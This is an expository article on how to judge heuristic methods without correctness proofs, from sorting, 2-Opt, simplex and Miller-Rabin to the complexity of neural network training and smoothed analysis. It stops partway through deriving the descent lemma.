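# Heuristic algorithms and neural network training: how to judge a method that works without a proof

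## What a proof of correctness gives and what a heuristic lacks

A heuristic algorithm is a procedure that people use because it gives good results, even though it lacks a guarantee they would like about the correctness of its answer, the quality of that answer or its running time. Heuristics are common where exact methods are too slow, as in route planning and circuit layout.

Neural network training, the method behind current language models and image recognisers, is also a heuristic. It regularly produces networks that work on problems whose worst cases computer scientists believe to be intractable, but no general theorem establishes in advance how the finished network will behave. Deciding how far to trust such a network requires knowing which guarantee is missing, and ordinary software provides an example of a full guarantee.

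### Sorting, and what a proof covers

An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous instructions that turns an input into an output. A specification states precisely which outputs are correct for each input. A proof of correctness is a mathematical argument that the algorithm meets its specification on every allowed input.

For example, the specification for sorting a list of numbers has two parts. No number in the output may be smaller than the one before it, and the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. Without the second part, a routine that overwrote the whole list with zeros would count as correct.

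Insertion sort meets this specification, and the proof is short. The algorithm takes the numbers one at a time and slots each into its place among those it has already handled. After the first step, the handled part is a single number, so it is in order. If the handled part is in order after *k* steps, slotting the next number into its place keeps it in order after *k* + 1. No step loses or adds a number, so at the end the whole list is in order. The proof doesn't depend on which numbers are in the list, so it covers every list, including lists that nobody will ever try.

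Proofs also exist for code that people would want to use at scale. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, by Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, proves that a fast sorting routine of some 900 lines of Java meets an 8-line specification. The proof has a million steps and took about four person-months. The researchers carried out 4,000 of the steps by hand, and software did the rest. The proof establishes the two properties above, and also that the routine always stops, never crashes with an error and changes nothing in memory except the list. It explicitly assumes that the machine does not run out of memory and that the list has at most about two billion entries.

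The work also exposed a bug that made the original version run forever on a list that repeated one value many times. Similarly, de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove the correctness of TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java, Python and Android, which they estimate runs on billions of devices. The proof failed because the routine was broken. An earlier bug report had led to a repair, but a suitably arranged list of 67,108,864 items still crashed the Java version.

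A proof of correctness covers every possible input, as long as its assumptions hold. No amount of testing can do that for a list of realistic length. The proof does not rule out failures caused by a faulty memory chip or by a specification that doesn't match what the user wanted.

### Three guarantees that can be missing

A cashier who wants to use few coins will usually hand over the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount due, then do the same for the remainder until nothing is left. Computer scientists call this a greedy rule. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, which takes three coins, when 3 + 3 takes only two. The rule is always quick and always gives the correct total, but it may use more coins than necessary. Testing every amount from 1 to 5 would reveal no fault, yet the rule uses one coin too many at 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that. With American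 coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, the same rule provably always gives the fewest coins. Whether a procedure is a heuristic therefore depends on what somebody has proved about it, and for which inputs.

An instance is one particular input, and a worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that holds for every instance of a given size. In *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, Roughgarden (2020) lists several measures that such a guarantee can cover, including the running time, how close the answer is to the best possible one, and the probability that the answer is right. A heuristic can fall short on any of these measures.

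Any answer the simplex method returns is correct, but the method has no guarantee of speed. It solves linear programs, which are optimisation problems where the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. An example is finding the most profitable production plan within limits on labour and materials. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid. The method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes, and stops at a corner with no better neighbour. In a linear program, that corner is the best point overall. The method is usually fast, and Roughgarden notes that it routinely handles millions of variables, although its running time grows exponentially on some contrived instances.

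The travelling salesman problem is the standard example for solution quality. It asks for the shortest round trip that visits each of *n* cities once, given the distances between them. The problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm for such a problem is both fast and correct on all instances. The 2-Opt heuristic doesn't guarantee the shortest tour. It starts from any tour and repeatedly removes two links, reconnects the pieces the other way round, and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. It stops when no such exchange helps.

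2-Opt stops at a local optimum, a tour that no single small change improves, but a much shorter tour may exist. In *The Approximation Ratio of the 2-Opt Heuristic for the Metric Traveling Salesman*, Hougardy, Zaiser and Zhong (2019) proved that a 2-Opt tour is at most √(*n*/2) times as long as the best one if the distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third city is never a short cut. Some instances reach that limit. For 1,000 cities the factor is about 22, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful to a haulier.

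One instance that reaches the limit has 18 cities in two halves, each made up of three clusters of three cities. The distance is 0 within a cluster, 2 between clusters in the same half, and 1 between any two cities in opposite halves. The best tour visits every city in a cluster before moving to the next and has length 6. But 2-Opt can get stuck in a tour of length 18 that crosses between the halves at every step, because no exchange of two links shortens it. 2-Opt isn't guaranteed to be fast either. *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP* (2023) reports that it usually ends within a few percentage points of the optimum but can take exponentially many steps.

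The third guarantee, of a right answer, matters most for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a large number is prime, because an answer to these can't be nearly right. The Miller-Rabin test looks for evidence that an odd number *n* is composite. It writes *n* − 1 as an odd number *d* times a power of two, 2ˢ, and picks a base *a* between 1 and *n* − 1. It then computes the remainders, on division by *n*, of *a* to the power *d*, 2*d*, 4*d* and so on, for *s* powers in all. If *n* is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is *n* − 1, so if neither is true, *n* is certainly composite.

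For *n* = 15 we have 14 = 2 × 7, so we only need to check the seventh power. With base 2 it is 128, which leaves remainder 8, and that proves 15 composite. With base 14 the remainder is 14, so 15 passes as prime. A version of the test that always tries the same few bases is a heuristic and does not guarantee a right answer. The mathematical software Maple once used such a version, and it reported as prime a 397-digit composite number that the mathematician François Arnault had constructed to pass the test with fixed bases.

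### Proved ratios and proved error rates

Two kinds of algorithm do not guarantee an exact answer but still have a useful proof, so they should not be classed as heuristics.

An approximation algorithm comes with a proved limit on how far its answer can be from the best. Christofides' algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, published in 1976, is fast and never returns a tour more than 1.5 times the shortest length, again assuming the triangle inequality. 2-Opt has a far weaker guarantee, but in practice it finds shorter tours. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, compared tours with the Held-Karp bound, a computable lower limit on tour length. They started 2-Opt from a tour built by a greedy rule and also ran 3-Opt, a related method that exchanges three links at a time.

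| Average excess over the lower bound | 100 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points in the plane: Christofides | 9.5% | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| Random points in the plane: 2-Opt | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Random points in the plane: 3-Opt | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Random distance tables: 2-Opt | 34% | 70% | 125% |
| Random distance tables: 3-Opt | 10% | 33% | 63% |

On points in the plane, the algorithm with the weaker guarantee gives the better tours, so a user who chose by guarantee alone would get longer ones. But in the last two rows, where the experimenters drew each distance at random, without any underlying geometry, 2-Opt's tours grew steadily worse as the number of cities rose. Its good record on one kind of map tells a user little about how it will perform on other kinds of instances, whereas a proved ratio holds wherever its assumptions do.

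A randomised algorithm makes some choices at random and has a proved limit on how often those choices produce a wrong answer. Miller-Rabin is one when it picks its bases at random. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible bases make the test accept it as prime, so one random round misses it with probability at most 1/4, and 20 independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 4⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹². A prime always passes. Beame, in *Randomized Algorithms*, regards an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which takes 50 rounds, as practically zero because a hardware fault is more likely.

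Beame's definition of the error rate requires that for *every* input, the probability of a wrong answer over the algorithm's own random choices stays below the limit. An adversary who picks the number cannot push that probability above the limit, because he cannot pick the bases. When an image recogniser is said to be 99% accurate, the probability is instead over which photograph comes along. The network will usually give the same wrong answer to the same photograph however often it is run, so an adversary who may choose the photograph can choose a bad one every time.

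### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces a negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. The last layer's results represent the answer, perhaps a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The weights start at random values, and training changes them.

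Training needs examples with known answers and a training loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits those examples. The smallest case has one weight *w* and predicts *w* times the input. Suppose the only example has input 2 and correct answer 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps approach *w* = 3, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to *w* = 5.8 and raised the loss to 31.36.

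A real network has millions or billions of weights. The loss has one slope for each weight, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts all the weights at once, taking a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, so it takes less computation but is somewhat noisy.

Backpropagation computes the gradient using the chain rule of calculus. If the prediction is *v* × *w* × input, where *v* and *w* are weights, then the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is its slope with respect to the prediction, times *v*, times the input. The first factor also appears in the slope for *v*. Backpropagation works from the output back towards the input and computes each shared factor once, so the whole gradient takes only a few times as much computation as a single prediction.

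Computing the slopes is separate from descending by them, but older writing often calls both "back-propagation". In *Back-propagation is a heuristic*, Humphrys applies the label "heuristic" to the whole training method. He compares training to crossing a dark landscape with a torch that lights only the spot where you stand. You can see the slope underfoot, but no finite number of steps can rule out a deeper pit somewhere else. Humphrys also cites 1990 work by Kolen and Pollack, which found that training is sensitive to the random starting weights, so a different start can lead to a different local optimum even with the same examples. 2-Opt has the same problem with its starting tour.

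### Five claims about a trained network

Someone who asks whether a network "comes with a guarantee" could have any of five claims in mind.

1. Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly.
2. Training reaches a low loss.
3. The network's accuracy holds on new data from the same source as its training examples.
4. Serious failures are rarer than a stated rate.
5. A stated property holds for every input in a stated set.

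Claim 1 can be proved in the same sense that a sorting routine can be proved correct. It has an exact specification, since calculus defines the gradient, and the chain rule shows that the procedure meets it. The usual caveats also apply. Computers round numbers, and a function with a kink has no slope at the kink, so someone has to specify what the program should return there.

But claim 1 gives very little assurance about the other claims. A correct gradient only gives the downhill direction at the current point. Claim 2 is that the descent ends somewhere good, and Roughgarden treats this as an open puzzle. Computer scientists used to consider fitting such networks intractable, yet gradient descent often reaches a local optimum quickly, and sometimes a global one.

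Claim 3 is his second puzzle. Modern networks are typically overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the training examples. Such a network could reach a loss of zero by memorising the examples and still be useless on new data. In practice these networks do surprisingly well on new data, and claim 2 does not explain why.

Claim 4 differs from claim 3 in what it counts. Accuracy gives a harmless error and a disastrous one the same weight. A network that is right 99% of the time is wrong on about 100 of every 10,000 inputs, and its accuracy is the same whether those inputs are blurred photographs of cats or pedestrians in the road. The rates that matter for serious failures also tend to be far below 1%, too low to measure with an ordinary test set.

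Of the last four claims, only claim 5 has the form of the sorting theorem, because it allows no exceptions within its set. It need not be the most useful of the four, since the property may be trivial or the set may leave out the inputs that occur in practice. A network could satisfy claim 5 for some modest property and still fail claim 3 badly.

### Why "a helpful answer" has no specification

To prove that a property holds for every input, one must first state the property with mathematical precision. For some properties of networks this is easy. For example, "For any patient under 50 kg, the recommended dose never exceeds 40 mg" completely specifies one property of an imaginary dosing network. It covers an unlimited number of patients and defines what would count as a violation for each of them.

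Nobody knows how to write such a specification for "the assistant gives a helpful answer". It would have to separate helpful replies from unhelpful ones for every possible question, and whether a reply is helpful depends on what the person already knows, why they ask and what they will do next. Two competent readers may disagree about the same reply. Even "the photograph contains a cat" has no definition in terms of pixel values, which is largely why people train a network on examples instead of writing a program.

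There are substitutes for a specification of helpfulness, but proving that a network meets one of them doesn't prove that its replies are helpful. One could specify the parts that are easy to state, such as that the reply is in English, runs to fewer than 300 words and contains no telephone number. A worthless reply can meet all of these requirements, just as a list of zeros satisfies the half of the sorting specification that asks only for order. Or one could train a second network to judge helpfulness and try to prove that it would always rate the first network's replies as helpful. That proof would be about the second network's scores. Whether the scores track helpfulness would be a separate question about a trained network, and all five claims would have to be settled again for it. The training loss is not a specification either, because it measures the network only on a finite list of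 examples.

This is less of a problem for claims 3 and 4. They require someone to judge only the sampled cases, and a person can often recognise a bad answer without being able to define one. Claim 5 needs a rule for judging cases nobody has looked at. For open-ended tasks, proof can therefore cover only the parts of good behaviour that somebody can write down, and the evidence for the rest has to come from samples.

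## What hardness theorems rule out, and why ordinary instances can be easier

Computer scientists used to call network training intractable because of hardness theorems. Such a theorem proves that no fast algorithm of a certain kind exists, usually assuming that a famous open question has the answer most people expect. It covers a precisely defined problem, a range of allowed instances and a standard for what counts as a solution. It applies to a real task only if the task matches on each of these points, and often the task doesn't.

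### Hard inputs for the simplex method

In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs that make the simplex method extremely slow. With three variables, the permitted plans in such a program form a slightly squashed cube. One route along the edges passes through all eight corners and climbs at each step. In one version, the corners on that route have heights 0, 0.06, 0.19, 0.25, 0.75, 0.81, 0.94 and 1. An edge also joins the lowest corner directly to the highest, but under a common rule for picking the next corner, the simplex method takes the long route if the designer chooses suitable units for the variables.

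With *n* variables the cube has 2ⁿ corners, so the simplex method takes about 2ⁿ steps. For *n* = 50 that is about 10¹⁵ steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. Roughgarden notes that such contrived examples exist for all the common rules. He calls the simplex method perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis, because it is usually so fast.

Choosing an algorithm by its worst case would also lead a user to prefer the ellipsoid method to the simplex method, which is much faster in practice. The ellipsoid method was the first algorithm for linear programs proved to run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*³. Interior-point methods, which came five years later, also have a polynomial guarantee and are competitive in practice. Klee and Minty's examples rule out such a guarantee for particular versions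 of the simplex method, but not for other linear programming algorithms.

### NP-hardness and how often a heuristic must fail

NP-hardness is a claim about every possible algorithm for a problem. The usual example is satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula made of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables that make every clause true. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but *n* variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments.

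Theorists compare problems by reduction, a fast translation that turns each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then also gives a fast algorithm for A. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow or wrong on some inputs.

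*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) describes a limit on how rare a heuristic's errors can be. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem can err on only polynomially many inputs at every length. This follows from a 1991 theorem by Ogiwara and Watanabe and applies to heuristics that make no random choices. The limit also holds for heuristics that can answer "don't know", if those answers are counted as errors.

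The theorem leaves room for very accurate heuristics. There are about 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits. A heuristic that erred on at most *n*³ inputs of each length *n* would fail on at most a million of them, a failure rate of about 10⁻²⁴. The theorem rules out a heuristic this accurate at every length. It does not rule out one that fails on one input in a billion, which would be accurate enough for most users. Such a heuristic errs on about 10²¹ of the 100-bit inputs, and this number doubles with each extra bit, so it eventually exceeds any polynomial. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it gives no figure for 100-bit inputs in particular.

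Later results rule out larger error counts, but these are still a tiny fraction of all inputs. If the count stayed below roughly *n* to the power log *n*, every problem in NP would have an algorithm that runs in nearly polynomial time, which theorists consider very unlikely. In 2008, Buhrman and Hitchcock extended the limit to counts that stay below 2 to the power *n*^ε for every positive ε, again under a widely believed assumption. Their result does not rule out a heuristic that errs on 2^√*n* inputs, which at 10,000 bits is 2¹⁰⁰ errors among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

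For some NP-hard problems, such a heuristic is easy to build by padding, which means requiring each instance of an NP-hard problem to end in a long tail of ones, roughly as many as the square of its original length. Nearly every string lacks the proper tail, so a program can reject it at once. Only about 2^√*n* strings of length *n* remain, and the heuristic may get all of them wrong. Its failure rate is close to zero, but it is useless to anyone who has a real instance to solve. Hemaspaandra and Williams present padding as a weakness of counting errors over all inputs, whereas a user needs the failure rate on the inputs that actually arise.

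### Training a very small network

To study training in the same way, theorists turn it into a yes-or-no question. Given a network's layout, a list of training examples and a target error, do any weights bring the total error down to the target?

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, analysed a network with *n* inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs yes if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit all the examples is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

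The proof, explained in *Lecture 19 Complexity I* (Liang and Zarifis, 2022), starts from a problem called set splitting. Given some items and a list of groups of those items, the task is to divide the items into two parts so that no group lies wholly within one part. For example, the items could be 1, 2 and 3, with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The corresponding network has one input per item, and its training set is as follows.

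| Input | Required output | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | no items |
| 100, 010, 001 | no | each item by itself |
| 110, 011 | yes | the two groups |

Suppose the output unit gives yes only when both hidden units do. Then for each single item, at least one hidden unit must reject it. A hidden unit that accepts 000 has a negative threshold. If it also rejects 100 and 010, the weights of items 1 and 2 are each at or below that threshold. Because the threshold is negative, the sum of the weights is below it too, so the unit also rejects 110. So one hidden unit cannot reject every item of a group singly and still accept the group. Assigning each item to a hidden unit that rejects it produces a valid split, so weights that fit the examples exist only if the items can be split.

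In this case the parts {1, 3} and {2} work. The first hidden unit has weights −1, 3, −1, the second has weights 3, −1, 3, and both have a threshold of −½. The full proof also needs extra examples to stop the output unit from combining the hidden units in another way.

Large-scale training differs from this problem in three ways. The problem fixes the network at two hidden units however many inputs there are, whereas an engineer whose network was too small would add units. It counts a single wrong answer as failure, while real training tolerates some error. Its examples encode a puzzle designed to be hard, unlike a collection of photographs. Blum and Rivest concluded that choosing a suitable network and input encoding is important.

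Earlier work left open whether the hardness result holds for units with smoother responses. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) proved that training a three-node network with one particular continuous response is hard. They also observed that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of inputs is constant.

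### A single unit and a tiny error

Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (Manurangsi and Reichman, 2018) proved that minimising the squared error is NP-hard for a single ReLU. The proof is a reduction from set cover, which asks whether *k* sets from a given list together contain every item.

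Their network has one weight for each set and two extra weights, *a* and *e*. The training examples ask the unit for these outputs, where ε is a very small number:

- *a* alone should give 1.
- *e* alone should give ε, in *k* + 1 identical examples.
- For each set, *e* plus the weight of that set should give ε.
- For each item, *a* plus the weights of all the sets that contain it should give 0.

Since *a* must be close to 1, the last requirement forces some set containing the item to have a clearly negative weight. If we call these sets chosen, the chosen sets cover every item. But each chosen set also adds error on its own example. If its weight is −1, the sum is negative and the unit outputs 0 instead of the target ε, which adds ε² to the squared error. The total error can therefore be as low as *k*ε² only if *k* sets are enough to cover every item.

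With 100 sets, ε is one millionth, so each chosen set adds 10⁻¹² to the error, which is too little to matter to anyone training a network. Manurangsi and Reichman also proved that coming within a large factor of the smallest error is NP-hard, but a large multiple of a tiny error may still be tiny. Scaling up the inputs without limit could enlarge the error. If the inputs and weights have bounded size, however, their algorithm gets within any fixed distance of the minimum in polynomial time. That time grows exponentially as the permitted distance shrinks or the number of units rises, and they describe the algorithm as impractical.

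For a single ReLU, the hardness also depends on there being no exact fit to the examples. If some setting fits them all exactly, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. With two ReLUs, even deciding whether an exact fit exists is NP-hard.

### Exact weights and finite precision

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, showed that the general training problem is probably harder than the NP-complete problems. They proved that the training problem and the existential theory of the reals reduce to each other. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. Theorists write ∃ℝ for the class of problems that reduce to this one, and most believe that the class is strictly larger than NP.

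With an NP-complete problem, one can at least try every candidate on a finite list, but there is no such list when the unknowns are real numbers. Abrahamsen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the problem of fitting eleven unit squares into the smallest possible larger square. A modest system of inequalities describes the problem, but when they wrote, mathematicians knew only that the larger square's side is between about 3.79 and 3.88.

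The researchers list three limits of their theorem. They designed the network's connections to make training hard, they require the exact optimum, and they assume exact arithmetic. They also suggest that the theorem helps to explain why people train networks by gradient descent rather than with the strong general-purpose solvers available for NP-complete problems. It does help to explain why no exact method competes with gradient descent, but it can't explain why gradient descent succeeds, because the worst case is just as hard for it.

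*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed the first limit. Its result holds for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Some of its instances have whole-number data but can only be fitted exactly with irrational weights, such as multiples of √2. A computer that rounds its numbers can't store those weights, so real training never fits these instances exactly. Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that a network with more hidden units than training examples can always fit the examples exactly, provided no two have the same input but different outputs. The hard instances therefore need at least roughly as many examples as hidden units, so overparameterised networks can fall outside the theorem.

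In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) replaced real numbers with fractions of limited length. Training ReLU networks then becomes NP-complete again, and backpropagation on them takes polynomial time. For networks whose units apply a polynomial such as squaring, both training and finding a chosen binary digit of the gradient are at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

Repeated squaring shows where the difficulty comes from. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.09, then 0.0081, then 0.00006561, doubling the number of decimal places each time. After 50 layers of squaring, an exact answer would need about 10¹⁵ places. Practical systems prevent this growth by rounding after each operation, and Doron-Arad and Mossel acknowledge that their model is still some way from practice. Their hardness proof also uses an unusual loss, although they obtain a slightly weaker result with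 a standard one.

Other researchers look for networks that an algorithm can train to the exact optimum. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks of constant size in which each hidden unit sends its output to at most one other unit. They also show how to replace any constant-size ReLU network with one that can represent at least the same functions and be trained exactly and efficiently. "Constant size" is a strong restriction because the exponent in the running time may rise with the size of the network, so such a guarantee can be useful for a network with five units but worthless for one with billions of weights.

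### Proper and improper learning

The hardness results for training all concern finding the best weights for a prescribed network. In learning theory, a proper learner must return a function of the prescribed form, such as a three-node network. An improper learner may return any function that a computer can evaluate quickly, as long as it predicts nearly as well as the best function of that form.

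Letting the learner output something other than the specified network can remove the source of the hardness. In Blum and Rivest's construction, a larger network can fit the six examples without finding a split, since nothing forces two hidden units to divide the items between them. Manurangsi and Reichman cite earlier work by Goel and colleagues, who showed how to learn a single ReLU improperly in polynomial time to within a fixed error when inputs and weights have bounded size. The replacement network of Brand and colleagues gives similar freedom.

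Training a large network is improper in this sense whenever a much smaller network would have been enough. The engineer does not need to find the smaller one. This matters because Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that computing the smallest adequate size is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

Improper learning also has hardness results, but they rest on different assumptions. One result assumes that no efficient algorithm can learn, from noisy examples, a rule that labels each input by whether an odd number of bits in a small, unknown subset are 1. If such examples arose in practice, using a larger network would not make the rule efficiently learnable.

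### Adding noise to the worst case

When a hardness theorem doesn't apply to ordinary instances, we still need a reason to expect a method to succeed on them. That reason has to come from a separate argument, which names a property of ordinary instances and proves that the method works when the property holds.

*Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) studies how long the simplex method takes when its input is slightly noisy. The analysis starts with any linear program and adds a small random amount to each number in it. The smoothed running time is the average over this noise, for the starting program that makes the average largest. Spielman and Teng proved that this time grows only polynomially with the size of the program and the inverse of the noise level. Very slow programs can still exist, but they must be so isolated that a small random change usually makes them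 faster to solve.

Roughgarden argues plausibly that this describes real inputs because measurements and estimates always contain errors. A furniture maker who enters 3.1 hours of labour per table may really need 3.08.

The early theorem was still far too weak to predict a running time. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2022) proved a much smaller limit in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, and Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced it again in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. The table compares the formulas for *d* variables, *n* constraints and noise with standard deviation σ. The last column uses *d* = 50, *n* = 100 and σ = 0.01, which matches the size of the 50-variable Klee-Minty program. It omits unspecified constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

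| Year | Formula | Growth if noise is 100 times smaller | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | σ⁻³⁰ *d*⁵⁵ *n*⁸⁶ | 10⁶⁰ | 10³²⁵ |
| 2022 | σ^(−3/2) *d*^(13/4) (log *n*)^(7/4) | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 2025 | σ^(−1/2) *d*^(11/4) (log *n*)^(7/4) | 10 | 7 × 10⁶ |

The 2001 value is far larger than the 10¹⁵ steps of the worst case it was meant to improve on. The 2001 result mattered because it proved that the growth is polynomial. The 2025 formula gives a believable number, and Bach and Huiberts show that no version of the simplex method can have a substantially better dependence on the noise. But they prove only that some version of the method meets this limit, so a user can't assume that the rule inside a commercial solver does too.

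The noise assumption is also questionable for many real programs. The labour needed per table is uncertain, but an all-wooden table uses exactly zero steel. A large linear program may consist mostly of exact zeros and ones, and Gaussian noise would turn every zero into a small non-zero number. Smoothed analysis helps explain why the simplex method is fast, but it does not prove that a particular factory's structured program will solve quickly.

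### Clusters that are worth finding

Clustering means dividing data points into groups of similar ones. In the *k*-means version, the goal is to place *k* centres to minimize the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. This problem is NP-hard, as are almost all natural versions of clustering. People often use Lloyd's algorithm, which assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It regularly finds the groups that a person would consider correct.

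Roughgarden suggests that clustering may be hard "only when it doesn't matter". Points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line form two obvious pairs. Stretching each distance by any factor up to 2 would leave those pairs as the best grouping. When points are evenly spaced around a circle, tiny changes can alter the best grouping, but there is little reason to want it.

Theorists have turned this intuition into definitions. An instance is perturbation-stable if changing the distances by up to a stated factor never changes its best solution. Many problems switch from NP-hard to solvable in polynomial time once instances tolerate changes beyond some threshold. A related condition, approximation stability, requires every solution with a nearly optimal score to resemble the best one. Several algorithms proven to work under such conditions are close to popular methods.

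These conditions are plausible for images of distinct objects and much less so for customers whose tastes vary continuously. They are also awkward to verify, because checking directly that the best grouping stays the best under every small change requires knowing that grouping, and finding it was the original problem.

### Structure in industrial formulas

SAT solvers are a clear example of a heuristic that does well on practical problems but badly on random ones. A typical solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what the clauses then force, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction, recording a new clause to avoid repeating the mistake. Hemaspaandra and Williams report that such solvers need exponential time on random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. Yet engineers used SAT solvers to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor.

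In 2003, Williams, Gomes and Selman proposed an explanation based on backdoors, which are sets of variables that, once given values, let a fast procedure settle the rest of the formula. If a formula has 10,000 variables and a backdoor of 20, the solver may need to try only about a million combinations, instead of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ that a blind search would face. In experiments, researchers found very small backdoors in many real formulas and showed that solvers are good at choosing variables from them. But for at least some natural fast procedures, a random formula with three variables per clause usually has only large backdoors, whose size grows in proportion to the number of variables.

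A small backdoor explains how a short search can succeed, but not why industrial formulas have one. Hemaspaandra and Williams tentatively propose that a second property, compressibility, makes practical formulas easy. Engineers build circuits from repeated modules, and airlines fly many routes with few types of aircraft, so the resulting formulas are repetitive enough that a short program could generate them.

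Their own counterexample, the pigeonhole formula, shows that repetition isn't enough. It encodes the claim that *n* + 1 pigeons can each have a hole to themselves when there are only *n* holes. The formula is highly repetitive and obviously false, but any refutation by the kind of reasoning these solvers use must be exponentially long, and solvers struggle with it unless someone adds a technique for recognising symmetry. By 2012, the best solvers were portfolios that used machine learning to recognise the type of formula and pick a suitable method.

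### Testing whether real inputs have the property

An explanation of this kind combines a theorem with a claim that real inputs have a certain property, and the claim can be false even when the theorem is proved. Roughgarden describes two ways to support the claim. A researcher can measure the property on representative inputs, or propose a model of how inputs arise and prove that it typically produces easy ones. The second way leaves most of the question open, because someone still has to compare the model with real inputs.

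The measurement is easy for computer memory. A small, fast store called the cache holds some of the pages of data in use, and when it is full, the system must discard a page to load a new one. For any fixed rule without random choices, some sequence of requests misses the cache every time. But programs tend to reuse pages they have used recently. Albers and colleagues proved in 2005 that discarding the least recently used page is then the best possible rule, with a miss rate that depends on how many different pages appear within a stretch of requests. If any stretch of *n* requests involves at most about √*n* different pages, a cache of 10,000 pages misses on at most 1% of requests in the long run. An engineer can check whether this guarantee applies by counting the different pages in a log of requests.

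Backdoors are harder to measure, but an easy industrial formula with only large backdoors would still count against the explanation. Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest a similar test for compressibility, which is to look for formulas that arise naturally, are easy for solvers and cannot be compressed. The only incompressible formulas in high practical demand that they could think of come from factoring the product of two large random primes, and those are hard for solvers. This agrees with their proposal, but one family of formulas is weak support.

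The factoring formulas also show that a heuristic's success on one kind of problem may not carry over to another. A solver with an excellent record on circuits may make no progress on a formula from cryptography, where the designer wanted the problem to be hard. The record is still accurate for circuits, but the new formula lacks the structure that let the solver succeed on them. The solver can also become less effective on circuits over time if engineers change how they design them.

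For neural networks, Roughgarden expects the explanation to depend on special properties of real data and of gradient descent. This is a reasonable research direction, but it doesn't yet give users anything to measure on a dataset before training. Convergence theorems make more specific assumptions about the network, the data and the learning rate, and researchers can compare these assumptions with actual training runs.

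## Comparing convergence theorems with real training runs

Claim 2 is that training reaches a low loss. Most proofs of similar claims start from the descent lemma, an inequality which guarantees that a small enough step of gradient descent lowers the loss. The required step size depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move.

### The descent lemma

Take a single weight where the slope is *g*, and suppose the curvature is at most *L* everywhere. Gradient descent moves the weight downhill by η*g*, where η is the learning rate. If the slope stayed the same all the way, the loss would fall by the slope times the distance, which is η*g*². But the slope can weaken by up to *L* per unit of distance, so by the end of the step it may have lost *L*η*g*, and on average over the step it has lost at most half of that. The loss therefore falls by at least η*g* × (*g*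 − *L*η*g*/2), or

η(1 − *L*η/2)*g*².

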